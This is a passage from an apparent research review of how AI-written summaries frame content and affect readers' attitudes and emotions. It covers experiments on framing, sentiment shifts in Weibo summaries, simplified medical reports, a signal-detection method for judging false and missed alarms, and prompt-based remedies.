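In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found a different result on participation. In two experiments on simulated social media, AI summaries improved the quality of users' comments without systematically making them more toxic, but reduced engagement. The results may differ because people in the interactive setting could post comments, which takes more effort than saying that they would. After reading a summary, people may also feel that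 someone has already made the point.

### Which experiments test framing alone?

Some of these comparisons isolate framing in the strict sense, where both texts keep the same facts, while others isolate it only in the broad sense. The largest effects come from the comparisons that are furthest from isolating framing in either sense.

| Comparison | What differs | Sense of "framing alone" |
|---|---|---|
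| Xu and colleagues, summary at the top or in the middle | Position only | Strict |
| Wang and colleagues, summary before or after the reviews | Order only | Strict |
| Shu and colleagues, GPT-4o or Wikipedia | Facts, order, wording and style | Broad |
| Govers and colleagues, written summary or comments alone | Added text that gives the sides more equal weight | Broad |
| Xu and colleagues, one-sided summary or none | Repetition of one side's claims, some of them false | Partly broad |
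| Govers and colleagues, percentages or comments alone | An added count of opinions | Neither, because it adds a fact |
| Wang and colleagues, positive or negative summary | Opposite claims about customers' opinions | Neither |
| Alessa and colleagues, summary or review | Length, and a more positive verdict than the reviewer's | Neither, because the summary is misleading |

The two strict comparisons both tested order, and both suggest that a summary influences people more when they see it first. Xu and colleagues' smaller effect (a d of 0.10 to 0.17) is the better guide, because Wang and colleagues measured how far the summary shifted people's attitudes at the moment it appeared, and a second text that repeats the first has less left to change. Repetition can't fully explain Wang and colleagues' result, though, because the reviews kept their influence when they came second.

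None of these experiments changes only the wording of a summary. The closest evidence is Feroz and Kunst's test of opinion headlines, in which milder words made no significant difference to conservative readers' judgements of bias or trust. Headlines are short, and those readers already distrusted the outlet, so the result is weak evidence of how someone would respond to a 100-word summary from a chatbot they like. Still, the effects of one-sided or misleading summaries may not carry over to a summary with the same facts and a few loaded verbs.

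For default summaries with a different choice of facts, the most relevant figure is the d of 0.14 from Shu and colleagues. It is within the 0.1 to 0.25 range that seemed likely from experiments on human-written texts. One-sided summaries produced effects of d = 0.25 to 0.27, even when the opposing claims appeared further down the page.

### Human summaries, newer models and later attitudes

Shu and colleagues compared a model's text with an encyclopedia entry written by people, not with a person's summary of the same source. The peer reviewer who questioned Alessa and colleagues' work raised the same issue, asking whether human summarisers would have changed the tone of reviews just as often. The researchers replied that nobody could hire enough people to summarise reviews on the scale at which companies use models, so the question is whether the models' biases are acceptable. That answer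 is fair for a shop with millions of reviews, but weaker for a newspaper or a hospital, where an editor or doctor could write the summary instead, and the choice may depend on whether the person or the model misleads readers less.

Some studies compare human and AI writing directly, but they don't test how summaries change readers' attitudes. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants chose between versions of research abstracts, and 45% preferred the version that a person had written and a model had edited. Purely human and purely AI-written abstracts got 27% to 28% each. Readers may prefer clearer prose without coming to different conclusions about the research. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which AI-written political and health messages persuaded people at least as well as human ones. Those messages were written to persuade, while a summary is supposed to inform.

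The models in these experiments are also old. Shu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used GPT-4o, and the models in Alessa and colleagues' study were mostly small or even older. A newer model could slant its summaries less by default, as the browser audit suggests, or could write more persuasively when it does slant them. Xu and colleagues' result should stay relevant longer than Shu and colleagues' because it depends on a summary being one-sided, which a company or user can still request from any model, rather than on how one model writes by default.

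The other large gap is that participants gave their opinions right after reading, before anyone had contradicted the text. Framed news stories written by people can still affect opinion two weeks later. A summary may leave a weaker memory than a full story because it contains fewer details, but its effect could last longer if people remember a short conclusion better than a long argument. Shu and colleagues could test this by asking the same questions about strikes a month later, but if half the initial effect remained, they would need about 3,200 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

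## Experiments on readers' emotions

Researchers have tested readers' emotions less often than their attitudes. No one seems to have shown that a default AI summary changes what people feel when the facts stay the same. The clearest effects come from texts by models that were instructed to write emotionally.

### One disaster story in five versions

Khatiwada and colleagues, who used stance entropy to check their rewritten articles, ran the most direct experiment. They used a news article about local emergency managers preparing for disasters without counting on FEMA, the US government's disaster agency. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrote it in four ways, combining a neutral or extreme tone with balanced or one-sided content. Prompts for the extreme tone asked for emotionally intense or charged language. Three political scientists reviewed rewrites of three articles, and the researchers chose the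 FEMA article because its versions were the most fluent and faithful.

In August 2025, 225 Americans each read one of the rewrites or the original, with 45 people per text. They then rated six emotions from 1 to 5, before learning that a model had rewritten some of the texts.

| Emotion | Original | Neutral, balanced | Neutral, one-sided | Extreme, balanced | Extreme, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
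| Disgust | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Anxiety | 2.84 | 3.07 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Anger | 2.93 | 3.02 | 3.24 | 3.51 | 3.18 |
| Resentment | 2.89 | 3.18 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| Surprise | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.82 | 3.02 |
| Happiness | 3.47 | 3.58 | 3.47 | 3.58 | 2.87 |

Khatiwada and colleagues highlight rises in disgust (from 2.62 to 3.36), anxiety (from 2.84 to 3.53) and anger (from 2.93 to 3.51). They compare the original with the extreme version that scored highest on each emotion, which was the one-sided text for anxiety and the balanced text for anger. Disgust was significantly higher than for the original in both extreme versions, but anxiety was significantly higher only in the one-sided version. The researchers report no significant difference in anger.

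The published statistics imply standard deviations of about 1.2 points for disgust and 1.1 for anxiety, so both significant increases were about 0.6 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With only 45 readers per text, significant differences like these probably overstate the true effects.

The researchers also tested six emotions, which made a significant result by chance more likely. Three (disgust, anxiety and surprise) differed significantly across the five texts, more than chance alone would usually produce. But none of the three would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests, since the lowest p-value was 0.010 and the correction would require 0.008.

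### How much of the rise comes from tone?

A model wrote each extreme version and a journalist wrote the original, so they differ in more than tone. Readers of the neutral rewrites also reported more disgust, anxiety and anger than readers of the original, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. These differences were not significant, but they are nearly half as large as the average rises for the extreme versions. A strictly neutral rewrite shouldn't make a disaster story more upsetting, so something besides tone may have contributed, such as chance or the way participants were recruited. Khatiwada and colleagues recruited people in batches, apparently one version at a time, so the groups may have differed before they read anything.

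Comparing the extreme rewrites with the neutral ones is a better test of tone, because models wrote all four. Combining the two versions of each kind gives differences of 0.43 points for disgust (d ≈ 0.34), 0.33 for anxiety (d ≈ 0.29) and 0.22 for anger. With 90 readers in each combined group, the difference in disgust would be significant if tested alone (p ≈ 0.02) and the difference in anxiety would fall just short, but neither would be significant after correcting for tests of six emotions.

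Comparing the two balanced rewrites comes closest to isolating framing in the strict sense. Readers of the extreme version were 0.49 points angrier, 0.33 points more anxious and 0.29 points more disgusted than readers of the neutral version, but none of these differences was significant. Even this comparison doesn't isolate framing completely, because the extreme rewrites often kept or strengthened direct quotations, while the neutral ones used fewer. A worried official's own words can affect readers regardless of the adjectives around them.

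Some participants also appear to have been careless. Readers of the original rated their happiness at 3.47 and their anger at 2.93, which is strange for a story about places facing disasters with less help. The researchers rejected 115 of the 225 written answers for faults such as copying from the article, going off topic or using a chatbot, but kept those participants' ratings. Careless ratings usually make the differences between groups look smaller, so attentive readers may have reacted more strongly than these averages suggest.

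The experiment is evidence of what can happen when someone asks a model to make a text dramatic. It used one story, and the texts were rewritten articles, not summaries. A summary is shorter, so it has less room to build up a feeling but also to include details that might calm the reader.

### Ratings of bias and trust

Readers rated the five versions of the article similarly for bias and trustworthiness. On seven-point scales, average ratings ranged from 4.80 to 5.36 for bias and from 5.20 to 5.44 for trustworthiness, with no significant differences. The paper's abstract states that extreme sentiment lowered trustworthiness, but before the researchers mentioned AI, readers rated the extreme versions slightly more trustworthy than the neutral ones (about 5.4 against 5.2). If the emotional effects are real, a text can upset readers without seeming more biased or less trustworthy to them.

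The abstract and the results also differ on the effect of disclosure. According to the abstract, telling people about the model's involvement "modestly improved trustworthiness". This is probably wrong, because the results section reports a fall of about 0.26 points (p = 0.042, d = 0.21), and Khatiwada and colleagues' conference slides also list a slight reduction in trust.

Even the fall in trust is weak evidence about disclosure, because participants saw the original article when they learned about the model. They may have trusted the rewrite less because they could now compare it with the original. A group that rated the rewrite twice without learning about the model would have helped separate these explanations. Participants' emotions changed little after the disclosure.

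Khatiwada and colleagues also asked whether people would rely on a summary that softened distressing news without altering the facts. About 29% said yes without conditions, 34% wanted a clear label and 25% wanted human oversight. Only 9% said they would not be comfortable at all. This suggests demand for such summaries, at least when people can assume they are accurate.

### Two sources of cheerfulness on Weibo

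Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, studied summaries that Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, had already released to the public. Weibo uses a model to summarise posts under trending hashtags. The model draws on only a small selection of the posts, about nine per hashtag in this study. A summary could therefore misrepresent the public mood either because the selected posts were unusually cheerful or because the model described ordinary posts too cheerfully.

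To separate the two, Liu and Zhang collected 2,421 summaries of hashtags that trended in November 2024, the 22,172 posts behind them and all 644,485 posts they could find under the same hashtags within a week. A sentiment classifier scored each text on a scale from about −2 (negative) to 2 (positive). The average was 0.39 for all posts, 0.45 for the selected posts and 1.04 for the summaries, so

total shift = selection + writing = (0.45 − 0.39) + (1.04 − 0.45) = 0.06 + 0.59 = 0.65

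The writing accounts for about nine-tenths of the shift.

Liu and Zhang put more weight on the finding that, for 1,939 of the 2,421 hashtags (80%), the selected posts differed significantly in sentiment from all the posts. But their test treats the average of about nine posts as exact. A typical hashtag had about 266 posts, so even nine posts picked at random would give a "significant" difference roughly 70% of the time. The average shift of 0.06 is better evidence of biased selection, because random differences should mostly cancel out across thousands of hashtags.

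The larger shift, which came from the writing, may reflect the model exaggerating whatever mood it found, making happy topics happier and sad topics sadder, rather than making everything more cheerful. This would still raise the overall average because happy topics were more common. The sample sizes in the second part of the study imply about 1,570 positive summaries and 640 negative ones. Separate averages for hashtags with mainly positive and mainly negative posts would show which explanation is right.

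The cause may also be specific to Weibo. Liu and Zhang noticed that the model tended to select posts from accounts with many followers and from verified institutions. They also pointed out that the Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" online, which could influence the training data and the design of the feature.

### Did the summaries change later posts?

At the time, only some trending hashtags had a summary. Liu and Zhang used this to test whether a summary's mood spread to later posts. They compared posts from up to the last day a hashtag trended with posts from the three days after it, for 2,209 hashtags with summaries and 2,728 without. Their estimate, called a difference-in-differences, is

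effect = (change in sentiment with a summary) − (change in sentiment without one)

Subtracting the second change removes any drift that would have happened anyway, such as people calming down as a story ages, as long as both groups of hashtags would have drifted equally.

If moods spread from summaries to posts, positive summaries should make posts more positive and negative summaries should make them more negative. The estimated effects were −0.041 for positive summaries (standard error 0.041, 95% confidence interval about −0.12 to 0.04) and 0.013 for negative ones (standard error 0.059, 95% confidence interval about −0.10 to 0.13). Both estimates have the opposite sign from the one expected, and neither differs significantly from zero. The confidence intervals make a large average effect in the expected direction unlikely. The result hardly changed when the researchers matched hashtags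 on type, popularity, length and time spent trending.

The summaries may still have affected the people who read them. Users had to tap a hashtag, scroll down to a folded summary and tap again to see the full text, and many probably never did. If 5% of the people who posted had read a positive summary, and it raised the sentiment of their posts by 0.4 points, the average would rise by only 0.02, which this study could not have detected. Some of the "before" posts may also have been written after the summary appeared, since Weibo usually added it while the hashtag was trending.

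Posts are an imperfect measure of readers' emotions. Most people who read a summary don't post about it, and those who do may express emotions they don't feel or hide their real ones.

### Summaries inside a discussion

Heseltine and colleagues had more control over what people saw. In their simulated discussions, the summaries that improved comments and reduced engagement also made people's comments more similar in meaning to the summary, but did not systematically increase negative affect (unpleasant emotion). The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose the most favourable analysis afterwards.

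Better comments and lower engagement may be connected. If a summary discourages people who would have written something short or angry from commenting, the average comment improves even if nobody writes differently. Researchers randomly assigned the summaries but could not control who chose to comment.

Comments may also resemble summaries either because the summaries persuade people or because they just remind people of the topic and keep them on it. In both cases, a summary's emphasis can reach people who never read it. Someone who reads a summary about the cost of a policy and then comments on the cost makes it more prominent for the next reader. Similar wording could also mislead researchers who measure emotion from text, because a person who borrows phrases from a calm summary may sound calmer than they feel.

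Because these experiments compare discussions with and without a summary, they can't isolate the effect of its tone.

### A brain scan in plain language

The closest test of an AI's default text comes from medicine. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 803 people to read either a radiologist's report on an anonymous brain scan or ChatGPT's plain-language version. They used the prompt "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?", which is much closer to what a patient might type than a request for extreme sentiment.

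People who read ChatGPT's version scored slightly higher on a quiz about the report (5.78 against 5.61 out of 7, d ≈ 0.12). Anxiety was almost the same in both groups (3.24 against 3.23 on a five-point scale, d ≈ 0.01). With about 400 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on anxiety runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.15, so for this report and these readers, the rewrite almost certainly did not have even a small effect on anxiety (usually defined as d = 0.2).

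However, the participants were reading about a stranger's scan, and a patient reading about their own brain has far more to be anxious about. The participants, who earned 25 cents each, may also have rushed. More than four-fifths had a degree, but nearly three-quarters scored below "adequate" on a standard test of health literacy. As with the disaster story, careless answers could have hidden a difference.

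Alarifi and colleagues draw attention to another result, which they call the "paradox of clarity". People who understood the report better were also more anxious (r = 0.18). They suggest that plain language can make patients more worried by letting them understand a finding without knowing whether it is harmless. This is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned understanding, and people who understood more may have differed in other ways. The trial is also a poor test of the idea. Even if understanding caused all of that anxiety, the improvement from ChatGPT's version would raise anxiety by only

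0.12 × 0.18 = 0.02 standard deviations

which is far too little to detect.

*Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* reports more hopeful results from real patients, whose anxiety rose after they received a conventional report on a heart scan and fell after they read an AI-written, patient-friendly version. But everyone read the conventional report first, so their anxiety might have fallen anyway as they got used to the news. The AI-written reports also compared the results with earlier scans, so patients may have felt calmer because of new information, such as learning that their heart had not got worse, rather than because of the friendlier tone.

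### Default summaries and the same facts

To show that a default summary changes readers' feelings through framing alone, an experiment must include a summary that a model wrote without instructions on tone, a comparison text with the same facts, and a measure of what readers feel. Khatiwada and colleagues measured feelings but told the models how emotional to be. Liu and Zhang studied default summaries but measured posts rather than readers' feelings. Alarifi and colleagues came closest to meeting all three conditions and found no effect, but the facts were not strictly the same because explaining a medical term adds information.

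The missing experiment on news would test how readers respond to summaries like those in the browser audit. Xia and colleagues found less anger and fear in those summaries than in the articles, but they didn't test readers. Their results suggest that summaries of political news are more likely to calm readers than to alarm them, though the effect would probably be small. Even when models rewrote text under opposite instructions on tone, readers' disgust and anxiety differed by a d of only about 0.3, and a summary written without such instructions usually differs less from its source than those rewrites did from each other.

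## Telling accurate alarm from exaggeration

If AI summaries make political news calmer, they help readers when the article exaggerated a danger but hurt them when it didn't. Fear and anger scores can't distinguish these cases because they measure a text's tone, not the severity of the events. Judging whether a summary is too calm or too alarming requires a standard for how alarming it should be.

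### Three standards for tone

One standard is that a summary should **keep the source's tone**, expressing about as much fear or anger as the text it condenses. This works best when readers want to know what the writer thinks, because a summary that leaves out a columnist's fury misreports the column. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* applies the same idea to moral framing. In automated, crowdworker and expert evaluations, its method preserved more of the source's framing without making the summaries worse overall. The weakness of this standard is that the summary also copies the source's misjudgements, such as a tabloid's panic or a company's calm about its own chemical spill.

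Removing emotion suits someone comparing reports from several outlets, or someone who avoids the news because it is upsetting. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that negative reporting lowers well-being and turns many people away from news. In the main chart of their browser audit, they label any fall in negativity, anger or fear "desirable". But if an evacuation order and a road closure get the same even tone, a person skimming both has fewer clues about which one needs action. Xia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that emphasis and emotional tone often convey importance and urgency.

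One standard is that a summary should **match the seriousness of the facts**, so it should sometimes be more alarming than its source and sometimes less. Of the three standards, only this one separates accurate alarm from exaggeration, but someone has to decide how serious the facts are, and the source may not contain enough information to tell.

In the water example, the town's report is dry, so the plain summary matches its tone and the escalated one doesn't. The flattened summary also matches the report's tone and contains no emotion, so it passes both checks even though it hides the reading above the limit.

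Under the seriousness standard, the result depends on how 22 units of lead affects a child. If a few months of exposure is harmless, the plain summary is about right. If it can cause lasting damage, the town's report is too calm, and so is the plain summary, which copies its tone. In that case the escalated summary's level of alarm fits best, though "insist" still suggests bad faith, which the findings don't establish. The flattened summary is too calm either way, because a reading nearly 50% over the limit deserves at least some concern.

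### Rating seriousness from bare facts

To measure how well a summary's tone matches the facts, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Reduce the source to a list of facts without evaluative words, and add any background a specialist would need, such as why the limit is 15.
2. Ask specialists who have seen neither the article nor the summary how alarmed a reasonable reader should be, from 1 to 5.
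3. Ask other people, who haven't seen the specialists' ratings, how much alarm the summary expresses, also from 1 to 5.
4. Subtract the specialists' rating from the alarm rating.

The subtraction makes sense only if a 4 means the same thing to both groups. Researchers could give everyone the same reference points, such as 1 for a delayed bus, 3 for advice to boil tap water and 5 for an order to evacuate.

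Road safety already has a scale of this kind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares crashes of self-driving cars with human baselines, uses written narratives to grade each crash by its worst injury: fatal, suspected serious, suspected minor, possible, or none apparent. These grades describe outcomes, so dramatic wording doesn't raise them. Coders must use only what the narrative supports and answer "unknown" when it lacks the information. They must also classify a car hit from behind at a traffic light as "struck" even if the writer blames it for stopping abruptly, which keeps the writer's opinion out of the classification.

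Another instruction is meant to keep coders from overestimating danger: they should assume by default that a reasonable person would not have reported the crash to the police, because drivers never report most minor contacts. Specialists rating news would need a similar reminder that most stories call for little alarm. Their judgements would also be harder, since no standard scale compares a tax rise with a court ruling.

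Researchers can use both sets of ratings to count false alarms, where the summary sounds alarming but the facts are ordinary, and missed alarms, where the summary sounds calm but the facts are serious.

### Why a calmer summariser may be no more accurate

Signal detection theory measures how well people or instruments tell signals from noise and, separately, how readily they say "yes". Researchers need to count both misses and false alarms to separate the two. A smoke detector that goes off less often may be better at recognising fires, or it may just be less sensitive to all smoke.

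Suppose a summariser handles 100 news items, 20 of which specialists consider truly alarming. The table compares this summariser with a version that a company has made calmer on every item, and with one that better distinguishes serious items from ordinary ones. All the figures are invented.

| Summariser | Serious items that sound alarming | Missed alarms | False alarms | Ordinary items that sound calm |
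|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 4 | 24 | 56 |
| Calmer everywhere | 10 | 10 | 7 | 73 |
| Better at telling them apart | 18 | 2 | 8 | 72 |

The usual measure of the ability to tell cases apart is

d′ = z(share of serious items that sound alarming) − z(share of ordinary items that sound alarming)

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. (It is a different measure from Cohen's d.) The original summariser makes 80% of serious items and 30% of ordinary ones sound alarming, so

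d′ = 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.36

For the calmer version, the shares are 50% and about 9%, and

d′ = 0 − (−1.36) = 1.36

The company has lowered the alarm in every summary by the same amount, 0.84 standard deviations. That removed 17 false alarms and added six missed alarms, but the summariser is no better at telling serious stories from others. The third summariser has a d′, the measure of that ability, of 2.56.

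Counting all errors together would hide this, because most of the items are ordinary and the total therefore favours calm summaries. The total falls from 28 to 17 when the summariser becomes calmer, but it would also fall, to 20, with a summariser that never sounded alarming and so missed every serious item.

The better choice between the first two summarisers depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed alarm is as bad as k false alarms, the original's errors are equivalent to 4k + 24 false alarms and the calmer version's to 10k + 7. The original is therefore better when k is above about 2.8. For celebrity news, a false alarm may well be the worse error, which would make the calmer version the better choice. For warnings about drinking water, most people would probably put k far above three, which would favour the original.

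Making every summary calmer also changes what readers can infer from the tone. The share of alarming summaries that are about serious items rises from 40% (16 of 40) in the original version to 59% (10 of 17) in the calmer one, so readers have more reason to take an alarming summary seriously. But a calm summary becomes less reassuring, because 12% of calm summaries are now about serious items, up from 7%.

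These counts depend on where researchers draw the line between "serious" and "ordinary". Researchers can avoid drawing one by correlating the specialists' ratings with the alarm ratings. The correlation doesn't change if every alarm rating falls by the same amount, so a summariser can't improve its score just by using a calmer tone throughout.

### Does alarm do readers any good?

A missed alarm matters most if alarm would have led readers to do something useful. The best evidence that it can comes from studies of fear appeals, messages that stress a danger to get people to follow advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. Messages that depicted more fear moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by an average of d = 0.29 relative to comparison groups.

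Messages seemed to have a larger effect when they assured people that they could follow the advice or that it would work. The average effect was 0.43 with such assurance and 0.21 without it. Most of this comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. But the pattern also appears within a study by Wong and Cappella, where the effect on intentions was 0.81 with strong assurance and −0.01 with weak assurance.

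A summariser that reports a danger should therefore keep any advice the source gives about it. None of the six findings in the water report covers how residents can protect themselves. If the report included a seventh finding that a certain filter removes lead, a summary that omitted it would leave readers just as worried but less able to act. Researchers could label advice separately on the fact checklist and count how often summaries omit it.

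Across 21 samples, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages depicting high and moderate levels of fear were about equally effective on average (d = −0.05), although the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24. If a moderate warning works about as well as a dramatic one, a summariser can remove some of the drama from a serious story without harming readers much.

The case for fear appeals is still disputed. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that fear appeals make people defensive and work only in rare cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no identifiable circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, but results varied widely between samples, and some showed negative effects.

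A newer review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study a flipchart led to the same uptake of tetanus vaccine with or without a fear appeal.

*When information security depends on font size* comes closer to testing presentation. The experiment varied how prominent and threatening a computer security warning was, with nearly 1,500 participants in five groups. The prominent, threatening warning produced more fear and a stronger intention to take precautions than the inconspicuous, mild one, though the differences among groups were small. People who saw the mild warning scored slightly lower on every measure than people who saw no fear appeal. That difference was not statistically significant, but it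 raises the possibility that a muted warning is no better than none.

**How much would a calmer tone cost?** In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear directly, the messages raised it by a full standard deviation (d = 1.00) and shifted outcomes by 0.30. Readers of Khatiwada and colleagues' extreme and neutral rewrites differed in anxiety by only about 0.29. If outcomes move in proportion to fear, the expected shift is

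0.29 × 0.30 = 0.09

This is a rough guess, because fear appeals usually change the content as well as the tone, and the content may cause much of the effect. The effect of tone alone is therefore probably even smaller. A summary that states a danger plainly probably protects people almost as well as an alarming one, but leaving the danger out could remove that protection entirely.

Tannenbaum and colleagues call a fear appeal effective if it moves people towards its advice, whether or not the advice is good, so an appeal's success also doesn't show that the fear was accurate. Their data include a 1974 study by Smart and Fejer in which warnings about marijuana had almost no effect (d = −0.05 for non-users and −0.17 for users), while a warning about a drug the researchers had made up had an effect of 1.66. Nobody could have had experience of the made-up drug to set against the warning. Readers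 of a summary on an unfamiliar subject are in much the same position, so they benefit most from accurate alarm and are most exposed to false alarm.

### When the alarming fact is missing

A summary can cause a missed alarm even when its tone suits the facts it contains. In a September 2026 paper, Sim and colleagues reportedly found that 19 of 20 AI summaries of a crash video left out that the car had hit a pedestrian. A calm description of a minor collision would get a normal tone score, and nothing in it would contradict the video. One video can't show how common such omissions are.

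The specialists must therefore rate the facts in the source. If they rated only the facts in the summary, a crash without a pedestrian would look minor, and the calm tone would seem to fit. Researchers could collect both ratings and split the total error in two:

alarm expressed − severity of source = (alarm expressed − severity of facts kept) + (severity of facts kept − severity of source)

The first bracket measures the error from tone and the second the error from omission. With invented ratings from 1 to 5, the results might look like this:

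| Summary | Severity of source | Severity of facts kept | Alarm expressed | Error from tone | Error from omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, escalated | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Water, flattened | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Crash without the pedestrian | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −3.0 |

Most of the escalated summary's error comes from tone, so milder words would largely fix it. Using stronger words in the other two summaries would be a mistake, because it would alarm readers without telling them why.

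AI summaries of patient records have a similar problem. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations now find missing information to be their most common failure. Lin and colleagues trained a detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. It predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would have included, then flags any that the AI summary doesn't cover. On hospital admissions held out from training, it predicted clinicians' choices better than a language model prompted to act as a judge, and checking a summary cost 3 to 13 cents.

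A news version of the detector could learn from journalists' summaries in the same way. It would probably flag a summary that omitted a pedestrian, since few journalists would leave one out. But it would also learn to overlook what journalists tend to overlook. If they seldom mentioned lead readings in poor towns, the detector would treat those readings as unimportant.

Summaries can also describe a harm but leave out who caused it. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) found that when models retold real events, the distortions tended to lighten the perpetrator's responsibility, even though fact-checking individual claims turned up no contradictions. Counting passive verbs didn't reveal the problem, because the models' stories contained fewer of them than the original articles did. Models left out the person responsible without justification six times as often in stories as in summaries,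 which suggests that having less freedom when summarizing helps prevent this. When a summary does leave the person out, a severity rating could miss it too, since a death is equally grave whoever caused it, but the fact checklist can catch it.

### Did the browsers remove fear with good reason?

Xia and colleagues' browser audit found that summaries reduced fear more often than they increased it, but the researchers did not have anyone rate how serious the events were. They read the 70 articles whose summaries had gained fear in all three browsers, along with 159 neutral articles whose summaries had gained negativity, and found much the same pattern of condensed criticism and lost context in both groups.

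Their examples suggest that not every increase was an exaggeration. Readers who had been counting on "DOGE dividend checks" were arguably better off learning in the first sentence that the payments were very unlikely. The reordered fire story is closer to a false alarm, because the fire was already under control. The Hill published a nuanced article about a contested Democratic primary, and the summaries used words such as "flashpoint" and "conflict". That looks like exaggeration, unless the contest really was that bitter.

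They did not similarly study articles whose summaries left out the fear, though these were far more common. Some of these summaries probably dropped a commentator's exaggerated prediction, while others may have dropped a justified warning.

Fear fell in 30% of the fearful articles about elections and 36% of those about religion, but in only 17% of those about crime and 18% of those about the Middle East. The browsers may have kept fear where people were in physical danger. But the same pattern could occur without any judgement of seriousness if the fear in crime stories comes mostly from the facts and the fear in election coverage mostly from commentary.

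Comparing stories within a topic would be a better test. Researchers could take 100 crime articles from which the browsers removed fear and 100 in which they kept it, and have specialists rate how serious the bare facts of each are. If the two groups were equally serious on average, the browsers would be removing fear regardless of how much danger there was.

### When people disagree about seriousness

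Specialists can probably agree fairly well on the danger of lead, but they can't settle how alarming a rise in illegal border crossings is, because people who accept the same figures disagree about how bad it is. In the audit, fear fell in 27% of fearful articles from right-leaning outlets, compared with 21% for left-leaning and 17% for centrist ones. Someone who thinks right-leaning outlets exaggerate threats will see this as a correction, and someone who shares those outlets' worries will see it as suppression.

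It helps to have raters first estimate what will happen, such as how many people will fall ill or lose their jobs, and then say how bad that would be. Evidence can settle disagreements about the estimates, so researchers should get them from people who know the subject. To judge how bad the outcome would be, they need panels from several sides of the issue, including people directly affected. In the water example, parents in the 14 homes and taxpayers who would have to fund new pipes might accept the same health forecast and still disagree about how serious it is.

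Averaging the panels' ratings would hide their disagreement. If left-leaning raters give an immigration story a 2 for alarm and right-leaning raters give it a 4, a summary at level 3 matches the average, but the first panel finds it exaggerated and the second finds it too calm. Researchers could instead count a false alarm only when every panel finds the summary too alarming, and a missed alarm only when every panel finds it too calm. They would report the remaining disagreements separately. A summary of the immigration story at level 5 would still count as a false alarm, because 5 is above both panels' ratings.

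The panels' ratings can also help show whether a summariser is politically slanted. Suppose the left-leaning panel rates an immigration story 2 and a climate story 4.5, while the right-leaning panel rates them 4 and 2.5. A summariser that expresses alarm at 2.2 for immigration and 4.3 for climate is on average 0.2 points from the left-leaning panel and 1.8 from the right-leaning one. A summariser that scores 3 and 3.5 is on average one point from each panel. Two stories are too few to show slant, but the same uneven gap across hundreds would be strong evidence of it, even if no summary contained a loaded word.

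A summariser can be equally far from both panels and still be wrong, though. If one panel rates the climate story lower because it rejects well-supported forecasts, a summariser that moves halfway towards that panel becomes less accurate. This is another reason to ask about forecasts and values separately.

Specialists can be divided too, especially about new risks. If five of ten rate a chemical's risk 1 and the other five rate it 5, a mildly worried tone based on the average of 3 would misrepresent all ten. The summary can describe the disagreement in words instead. It should include how many specialists hold each view, because "experts disagree" is equally true of a five-to-five split and a nine-to-one split.

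## Limiting framing by prompting, decoding and training

A good remedy for framing would reduce false alarms without increasing missed ones. Developers can change the prompt, how the model picks its words (decoding), or the model itself through training. Most researchers who have tested such changes had a simpler goal, such as preserving the source's sentiment or making the summary sound neutral. A remedy that met such a goal may still have removed justified warnings.

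### Warning the model in the prompt

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies on two small Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini, using the same news interviews and product reviews they had used to count sentiment changes. Fifteen were for summaries. The simplest was to prompt the model as "an unbiased summarizer", with instructions to preserve the original sentiment, avoid framing bias and not omit the middle of the text.

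The table shows how often a summary's sentiment differed from its source's, with that prompt and with two remedies explained below.

| Texts and model | No remedy | Warning prompt | Summarising in thirds | Fewer negative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 20.9% | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| News, Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 26.6% | 24.9% |
| News, Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 24.9% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
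| Reviews, Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 18.9% |
| Reviews, Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 15.1% | 13.6% |
| Reviews, Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 25.5% | 22.6% | 25.0% |

The warning prompt was the only one of the 15 that reduced sentiment changes in news for all three models. The reduction was about one percentage point, which could easily be chance with 1,000 summaries per figure.

The results for reviews look odd because all 15 remedies increased sentiment changes for Llama 3.2 3B and reduced them for Phi-3-mini, though the remedies work in very different ways. The share of summaries that favoured the opening of the source also rose in 89 of the 90 combinations of remedy, model and collection, even with prompts that asked for balanced coverage. The baseline runs, which used no remedy, may have differed in some other way, such as the length of the summaries, so it is safer to compare the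 remedies with one another than with the baseline. On news, the warning prompt beat the other two remedies in the table by 3 to 9 points.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* tested four such prompts on summaries that combined several news articles. Step-by-step guidelines gave the most consistent improvements, but as a side effect of the debiasing prompts, models from all three families mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. None of the prompts did much to bring the summaries' sentiment towards the main people and organisations closer to that of the sources. Having the largest model in each family pick the fairest of several summaries didn't help with that either.

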